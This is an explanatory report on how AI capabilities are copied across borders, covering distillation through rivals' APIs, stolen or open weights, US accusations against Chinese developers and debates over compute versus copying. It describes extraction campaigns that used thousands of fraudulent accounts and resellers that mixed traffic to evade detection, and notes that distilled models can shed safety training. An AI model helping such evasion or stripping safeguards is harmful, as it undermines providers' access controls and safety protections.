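# Copying AI capabilities across borders: distillation, copied weights and the history of industrial catch-up without patents

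## How an AI capability can be copied across a border

Copying an AI capability means using something another developer produced to build or obtain a model that can do what that developer's model already does. A few companies, most of them American, make the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Several Chinese companies are some months behind. A developer or country at the frontier is a leader, and one trying to catch up is a follower. The lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it.

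When the leader and the follower work under different governments, the leader may have little power to stop the copying. How far the follower can get depends on how developers make AI models and which parts of the process an outsider can access.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors.

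In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network trillions of words of text and train it to predict each next word from the words before it. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language, facts and computer code, but it makes a poor assistant because it only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then post-train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they gather examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the skill of models that write out intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before answering.

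According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, assembling the chips, data and specialists to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, rather than from larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an example. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, described it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released only in July. It has 3 trillion parameters, or weights.

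All of this takes computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and a speculative figure ten times as high for o1, an earlier OpenAI model. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, such as testing whether a method that works in a small model still works in a large one, and a smaller share for final training runs.

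Chips are also the input that governments find easiest to regulate, since they are physical goods and very few factories can make the best ones. Export controls forbid shipping certain goods abroad without a licence, and the United States applies them to some advanced AI chips. Compute governance is the broader practice of regulating AI through chips and computing power, for example by placing duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Countries start with very unequal shares of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

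A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for a leading model is several terabytes. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own chips and change it by further training.

Most leaders therefore keep the file and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's machines, and the customer receives text but never the weights. The developer can monitor requests, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot put the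 model on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them that day. A developer cannot reverse the release of weights, because users can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines that no one else can monitor. For this reason, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the risk of misuse after release as irreversible.

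### What the follower gets, and what it must still supply

**Training on outputs.** A follower with only API access can send the leader's model many prompts, collect the answers and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, with the leader's model as the teacher and the follower's as the student. In the original form, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer, which are more informative than the answer alone. Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs do not expose the information this requires. Distilling a rival's model through its API therefore usually means training on the text of its answers.

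Distillation gives the follower a set of worked examples, which can save it the trouble of writing good answers itself. The set can be small. Ho put the amount needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 at around 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. But the follower still needs a capable student model and chips to train it on. It also needs engineers who can judge which outputs to use because, as Lambert notes, researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. Some of the most useful text may also be missing, because OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning requires the student's own attempts, which another model cannot produce for it and which take most of the computing power at that stage. In Toner's account, distillation lets a developer speed up or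 skip parts of the work, but not copy a whole model.

Distillation is a standard technique and is lawful when the teacher model's owner permits it. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The disputes concern unauthorised distillation, which breaks the owner's terms of use or limits on access. The large American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and in 2026 they and several US agencies accused Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale.

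**Obtaining the weights.** A follower can download the weights if the owner has published them, or steal them through a computer intrusion or with an insider's help. Either way, it gets everything the model can do without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner says it takes to make one. It still needs enough chips to hold and run the model, and more if it has many users. The weights don't include the training data, the training code or any record of failed experiments, so the follower can use and adapt the model but still has to work out how to make the next one.

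**Rebuilding the method.** Sometimes just knowing that an approach works helps others rebuild it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once somebody has succeeded, others know that the effort is worth making.

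Hints also travel through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Toner observes that an important training secret may fit into a single sentence, and that in 2023 an intruder took information of this sort from OpenAI's internal messages. The follower still needs its own chips, data and engineers with tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and that documents do not fully capture. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader would use those months to move further ahead. Such immediate understanding is hypothetical. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have a good deal to work out for themselves.

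Developers often combine these channels. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the reasoning models that followed o1. DeepSeek then used R1's answers to train smaller open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, producing a family of small reasoning models. DeepSeek needed no permission for this last step beyond the open licences.

### Weak enforcement

Enforcement is weak when the owner of a capability lacks a legal right to stop copying abroad, a court that can hear the case, or an authority willing to act. An owner can have one of these without the others.

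Copying may not violate any legal right. The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, and for decades a Dutch manufacturer could copy a foreign invention without breaking Dutch law. The law is less clear for AI. The American companies regard unauthorised distillation as a breach of their terms of service, and so of contract. Toner raises the possibility that it is also improper acquisition of a trade secret. Someone who sees that a method works and rebuilds it from public information usually infringes nothing, unless a patent covers the method.

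Even where a legal right exists, the copier may be beyond the reach of the courts. A Californian court can do little to a company with no staff or property in the United States, particularly one that bought its access through accounts under false names. US courts could reach Linwei Ding, a former Google employee who took large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips, because he lived in California. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act.

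Lastly, the authorities in the copier's country may not want to act. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, they concluded that the practice was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. China disputes the accusation, and its embassy had already dismissed a similar White House charge as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Whichever side is right, a government that denies any wrongdoing is unlikely to prosecute anyone for it.

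### How far behind followers are

The most common measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison only approximates the gap between countries, because American companies also publish weights and some Chinese models are closed. However, the strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese.

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points and the best closed model scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's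 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

On cybersecurity the gap looks about twice as long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry and Jaeho Lee for Epoch AI, found that the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

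Timing explains part of the difference. A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The cybersecurity figure dates from 16 October, before that release, so it excludes the model on which the three-month figure is based.

The lag probably also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for January to May 2026, shorter than its cybersecurity figure. *Open-weight models*, also from Epoch AI, lists a gap of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag also varies within cybersecurity. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier on short, specific tasks, but on long simulated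 attacks it matched a model nearly seven months older.

The true lag may be longer than the headline figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Lambert believes that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are. Raschka notes that the leaders may also have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models.

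A follower could come to be three or seven months behind in very different ways, and there are three competing views of the part copying plays. The first is that copying erases the leader's advantage and governments must stop it. This is close to the position of the White House official Michael Kratsios, who warned in a memo that distillation yields models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The second, which is roughly Epoch AI's view, is that computing power and know-how still determine who keeps up, so copying narrows the gap without closing it. The third is that copying is the normal way for followers to catch up, in AI as in earlier industries. Lambert leans towards this view in Interconnects, where he calls training on other companies' APIs "a natural evolution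 of AI models".

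## The view that copying erases the lead and must be stopped

On this view, a leader pays for research, chips and failed experiments, and a follower then takes the result for little more than the price of some customer accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the US security agencies all hold some version of it. The fullest statement is *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

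### The argument

Frontier models cost a great deal to develop but very little to query. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman cite Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. The companies hope to earn this back by selling their models' answers, so they cannot keep those answers private. Cybersecurity and staff vetting can protect the weights but, as CNAS points out, they do nothing to stop distillation.

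The next step in the argument is that the student picks up the teacher's skill. CNAS describes four ways a follower can use a stronger model. The stronger model can write synthetic training data, such as invented tasks with worked solutions. It can reveal reasoning traces, sometimes even when its developer tries to hide them. It can clean a training set by picking out duplicates and faulty reasoning. It can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Almost any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a student has moved a whole codebase to another programming language without breaking anything.

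CNAS expects these gains to compound. A student model that starts from better examples solves more problems during reinforcement learning, and so learns from harder ones. Other Chinese developers can then distil the improved student without using an American API.

A distilled model may gain its teacher's skill without its safeguards. American developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. But a student model learns only from answers to the questions the follower chose to ask, and a follower that wants coding skill has little reason to collect refusals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities but little or none of their source's safety training. Wildeford and Bearman add that this could also lower safety standards among the leaders. Several AI companies judge a release by how much risk it adds to what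 is already available, so a less safe Chinese model would make a riskier American one look acceptable.

This part of the argument is a prediction about what followers will choose to do, because they can always add their own safety training. Some already train in other kinds of restraint. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its own models to steer away from such subjects.

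Finally, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that distillation undercuts, through software, the US export controls on chips that are meant to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. CNAS explains that American chips generate the training data, which frees the follower's own chips for other uses. Anthropic adds that people who don't know about the distillation see rapid Chinese progress and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. Wildeford and Bearman compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers planned their defences badly because they believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in missile production.

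Anthropic also argues that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for export controls. The two claims are compatible only if distillation somewhat reduces the computing power a follower needs, but the follower still needs a lot. Holding both means conceding a good deal to people who think computing power decides who keeps up.

People who want governments to intervene usually cite military use. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers and finds that military researchers also distil models directly. In one paper, researchers from an army unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code almost as well. GPT-3.5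 was already old and the task is narrow, although Cheung notes that such papers appear a year or two after the work. Most of the military concern is about the army's use of DeepSeek and other Chinese commercial models, so its strength depends on how much distillation contributed to those models.

### What the companies reported

In a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work (Taipei Times, 2026). Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters reported that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

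Eleven days later Anthropic published much more detail. It had found three campaigns, by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. The resellers ran large networks of accounts, replaced any that Anthropic closed, and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

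A still larger allegation became public in June, when Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter that Anthropic had sent to two senators on 10 June. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the requests concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps.

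| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, agentic reasoning |

DeepSeek is the best known of the companies in the February disclosure, but it made less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax made nearly four-fifths.

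The evidence that these companies were behind the traffic is fairly good. Anthropic matched internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and linked the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, and ordinary customers would be unlikely to switch in such a coordinated way. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic published its counts and conclusions without the account records behind them.

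### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, alleging that foreign entities based mainly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American AI models. The memorandum named no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers and to look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

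According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios accepted that the copies do not fully match the originals. He claimed only that they perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. A company with a cheaper product that is nearly as good can take the leader's customers while still being behind in capability.

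The security agencies went further on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also attacked the $5.6 million training cost that had made DeepSeek famous, on the grounds that it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. (The figure covered only the final training run in any case.)

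The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing only that it was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this does not mean the government directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The agencies inferred the "critical core" claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how hard the companies tried but not how much of the finished models came from distillation. A few months earlier, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, had conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one company. The advisory adds details of which models each company used and which skills it was after, but it does not measure what any company gained. Cheung, who also wants the practice stopped,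 concludes that its role in China's AI industry is "not decisive".

### Teachers that came after their students

Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and eight of the twelve American models came out after that. Claude 3.7, for instance, came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. None of the eight could have been used to train the original R1, the model that drew so much attention in Washington.

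Later versions explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May version of R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to V3.2. But nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies may have listed everything they knew about DeepSeek's distillation under its two best-known models.

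The advisory therefore offers little evidence about the original R1, and it doesn't show where that model's reasoning came from. The only listed teacher models that existed early enough belong to the GPT-4 family, and none of them was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 most resembled, is not on the list. In written testimony to the House committee on China, Mahmood (2026) cited the committee's own 2025 conclusion that DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of OpenAI models to create R1. That may be right, since DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and could have trained V3 on GPT-4o's outputs.

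Moonshot's list has an oddity of its own. It includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's own open-weight models, so using it required no false accounts.

The sharpest dispute is about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Within a week, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation, but the agencies repeated it in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

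Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have set a record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had opened to the public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply, along with researchers who complained that officials had given no justification for the claim.

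Xian's figure of 15 days is probably too low. Freifeld reported that Anthropic switched off access to its latest Fable and Mythos models worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted them on 12 June, so some customers must have been using them before then. If Moonshot had access through a reseller in early June, it had at least a month to use the data.

A month is still a short time for distillation to help a new model, and Lambert argues from the timeline in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 likely had no impact on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. Distilled answers are most useful in supervised fine-tuning, where they give a model its first examples of how to reason in a new field. Lambert describes this stage as the start of a long process, because the developer then has to generate and filter more data and run a great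 deal of reinforcement learning. He thinks using Fable 5 as a grader during reinforcement learning would cost too much and bring only a small gain. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building open models have had trouble switching to stronger ones.

Both sides could be right about the facts. The agencies described what Moonshot collected and what it wanted the data for, while Lambert's objection is about the data's effect. Moonshot may well have gathered Fable 5 answers in June or July and added some to a late round of fine-tuning, when most of K3's abilities were already in place. Even if those answers came too late to matter much, Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models. It had made its 3.4 million exchanges with them by February, which left plenty of time to influence K3.

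### From queries to gains

Counts of exchanges measure attempts at copying, so to get closer to the gains, CNAS uses Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with DeepSeek-R1's entire supervised fine-tuning dataset, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even one company's share of the exchanges would be larger than that dataset "by orders of magnitude".

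That is too strong. An equal three-way split would give each company roughly 8 to 21 times as much as the R1 set, and the split was far from equal. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 set. Lambert thinks DeepSeek used such a small sample to start an internal model or run a minor experiment. The comparison holds up much better for MiniMax, whose share would be at least 120 billion tokens.

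Some of the traffic may not have been for training. The agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. That breaks Anthropic's rules on access from China and probably made MiniMax's engineers faster, but it is different from teaching a model to imitate Claude. Anthropic looks for repetitive requests aimed at a narrow skill, which should filter out much of the ordinary use, though it has not published an error rate.

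The models themselves also show signs of copying. Cheung describes a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. Lambert agrees that these misidentifications come from fine-tuning on another model's answers, but they are weaker evidence of a deliberate campaign, because chatbot answers are all over the web and a developer can pick them up by accident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, and a model trained on that text can inherit it. Bessent's claim would be better evidence if the government released the tests.

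CNAS's main reason for believing that distillation brings large gains is that companies keep doing it. It argues that these companies are technically skilled and compete in a ruthless market, so putting this much effort into something that didn't benefit them would be a remarkable mistake. Their persistence does show that they expect to gain more than they spend. But supporters of the view also insist that distillation is cheap and goes unpunished. A company will keep doing something cheap even for a small benefit, so the easier copying is, the weaker the companies' persistence is as evidence of a large gain.

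CNAS also notes that China has few firms that supply expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models instead. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if their developers had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract. But CNAS itself says the pattern fits just as well with companies putting limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

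The accusers have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheap Chinese models, and Anthropic made the Alibaba allegation while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and asking Congress for tighter controls on chips. But the allegation could also have hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, expected investors to worry mainly about whether a company that others can copy will stay profitable. Commercial interest is therefore a poor reason to doubt that the campaigns took place, but a better reason to be cautious about how much they achieved, because the companies want outsiders to see their rivals' progress as borrowed.

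A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and compare the results. CNAS considers this infeasible for outsiders, who would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, none of which they can get. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese companies could run a version of the test, but they have little reason to publish the results.

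## The view that computing power and know-how still decide who keeps up

Outsiders cannot measure how much distillation added to the Chinese models, so people who doubt that it decides who keeps up point to the other things a developer needs, above all chips and engineers who know how to use them. American companies have far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

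### Making up for a tenfold gap in compute

In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could use it well enough to compete. A more efficient method isn't enough, because the leader may adopt it too. If the leader has ten units of compute, the follower has one, and a new method doubles what both get out of each unit, they have the equivalent of twenty and two, so the leader is still ten times ahead. The ratio shrinks only if the method helps the follower more.

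A follower that tries to invent better methods than the leader is at a disadvantage, because developers find new methods largely by running experiments, and a follower has the computing power to run fewer of them. Some inventions also help more in larger models, as did the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. And the leaders can outbid everyone for staff. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Scarce computing power might help in one way, since a risky idea costs less to try on a small training run, and DeepSeek has come up with several admired techniques. But the Transformer and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, and Ho expects companies with a lot of compute to go on innovating faster.

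Rebuilding the leader's methods is cheaper than inventing new ones, but Ho doubts that it is ten times cheaper. As a rough guide to the size of such spillovers, Ho cites research on ordinary firms, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Leaders also benefit from other people's ideas. Large American developers read the academic literature, can study open models as easily as anyone else, and hire researchers away from poorer institutions. Ho has heard that Anthropic, one of the richest developers, rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1.

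Ho takes distillation, or training on the leader's outputs, more seriously than any other approach. The savings vary enormously from test to test when DeepSeek-R1 is the teacher, so Ho looks for cases that cover a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for a sixfold saving at most. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests, especially of factual recall. Neither the data saved in the first example nor the parameters saved in the second convert neatly into compute. Ho's "weak" guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad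 set of skills several-fold but not tenfold, with much larger savings for a developer that wants only one narrow skill.

A several-fold saving in compute could still shorten the lag considerably. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and distillation lets the follower do four times as much with what it has, so that the effective gap falls from 10-fold to 2.5-fold. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold each year, the follower's lag would fall from twelve months to about five. In this hypothetical case, compute would still decide who leads, but copying would remove more than half of the delay.

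Companies with plenty of compute also distil, which reduces the follower's relative gain. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. Nvidia has plenty of chips, yet it trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. Leading companies also use internal models to write training data for the models they sell. But the company in the lead has no stronger rival to learn from, so distillation probably favours followers overall.

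### What the student has to learn for itself

People who train models make a different argument, about which parts of training produce the big gains. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argues that a rival's outputs help mostly at the start of post-training, a point he also made about Kimi K3. A few years ago, such outputs could take a model most of the way to the frontier. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so Lambert thinks distillation contributes a shrinking share of the final performance. According to Lambert's outline, Z.ai's published recipe for GLM-5 has one stage of supervised fine-tuning followed by three of reinforcement learning.

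Lambert and Brand point out in *Open models recap* that nobody has caught up with GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs. If distillation were enough, anybody could do so, since these outputs are much easier to get than Claude's. Switching to stronger teacher models is difficult, as shown by the best open dataset of reasoning examples, which still comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model. Lambert suspects that the Chinese companies have found a way round this difficulty, which would itself be know-how.

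In June 2026 Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, made the case in more technical detail, arguing that the large jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Another model's solutions can make training worse at this stage, because the student model needs to learn which of its own actions lead to a right answer. Millidge accepts that the student must be able to solve a few of the problems before reinforcement learning works, and that distilled examples are a good way to get it to that point.

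A developer can instead have its own model try each problem many times, keep the correct answers and fine-tune on those, though this wastes some compute. In the original R1 research, DeepSeek went further and trained one version from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. That version was somewhat erratic and less efficient to train, but it learned to reason.

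Human experts could also replace the teacher model. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have specialists solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge describes this as distilling from humans, and sees no reason why Chinese experts couldn't do the same work. Developers prefer to query a model because using experts would be slower and much more expensive. There are signs that the switch has begun. By July, Lambert and Brand had heard of new Chinese companies selling training data and of developers wanting to buy it.

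Lambert and Millidge have both trained models on other models' outputs, so they know the work firsthand. They would also lose something if governments restricted it.

### The price of a good start

However, reinforcement learning may be affordable only because distillation gives the student model a good start. The security researcher Thomas Dullien explains why on the blog addxorrol (2026). If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its developer needs hundreds or thousands of attempts to collect a reasonable variety of correct solutions. Once the leader has done that search and put the improved model on sale, a follower can ask it for solutions. If training on them raised the student's success rate from 1% to 25%, it would need about four attempts for each correct answer instead of a hundred.

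Millidge answers that getting the first few successes rarely holds a project up. Developers struggle more to build a wide range of tasks and checking programs that the model cannot fool, and a rival's answers help little with either. This is probably right for mathematics and ordinary coding, where a good pretrained model already solves some of the problems. The first successes are harder to get in a new field. Lambert gives the example of a research-level physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead, and he and Brand think that distillation can gain a follower "a few months" in such a field.

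Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, goes further than Dullien. Thompson argues that the growth of reinforcement learning has made distillation more valuable, because followers can use the leader's models as teachers instead of building their own training tasks. Lambert takes this to mean that the leader's model grades the student's attempts. He objects to the cost and says the strongest models are probably too slow for the job, recalling a figure of 20 to 40 million attempts for the last reinforcement learning run by the American start-up Thinking Machines.

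A company that can afford a frontier training run could probably also pay for the grading. At the price Thompson gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 per million tokens read, a grader could read 20 to 40 million attempts of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each for $1 million to $5 million. Its written verdicts would cost extra, and long agentic tasks could multiply the bill. The number of requests is a bigger problem. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges in the whole Alibaba campaign, and by September it had tied more than 23 million to Moonshot, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Grading a single training run would take about as many requests as either campaign, and all of them would have to go through false accounts quickly enough to keep the follower's chips busy.

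Lambert concedes in Interconnects that API access is one of the few ways a company with money but too few chips can get "more compute", because the leader's chips generate the training data. If he is right, export controls on chips make distillation more attractive, and a follower's total compute includes what it rents through the leader's API.

### The main reason, or one of several

Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation was unlikely to be the "sole—or even primary" reason why Chinese companies could follow so quickly. She said other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important, including the ability of Chinese scientists and the theft of secrets by other means. This was a judgement, since she also said that public information did not show how much distillation contributed. Her testimony predates Anthropic's disclosure of the Alibaba campaign and the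 security agencies' advisory.

Officials in Washington disagree with her. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a US official says the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and none gave figures.

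Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, supports the official view by arguing that a cycle of a few months from distillation to release explains this lag better than independent innovation does. Ho instead attributes the lag to a steady ratio of compute, which would explain its regularity equally well.

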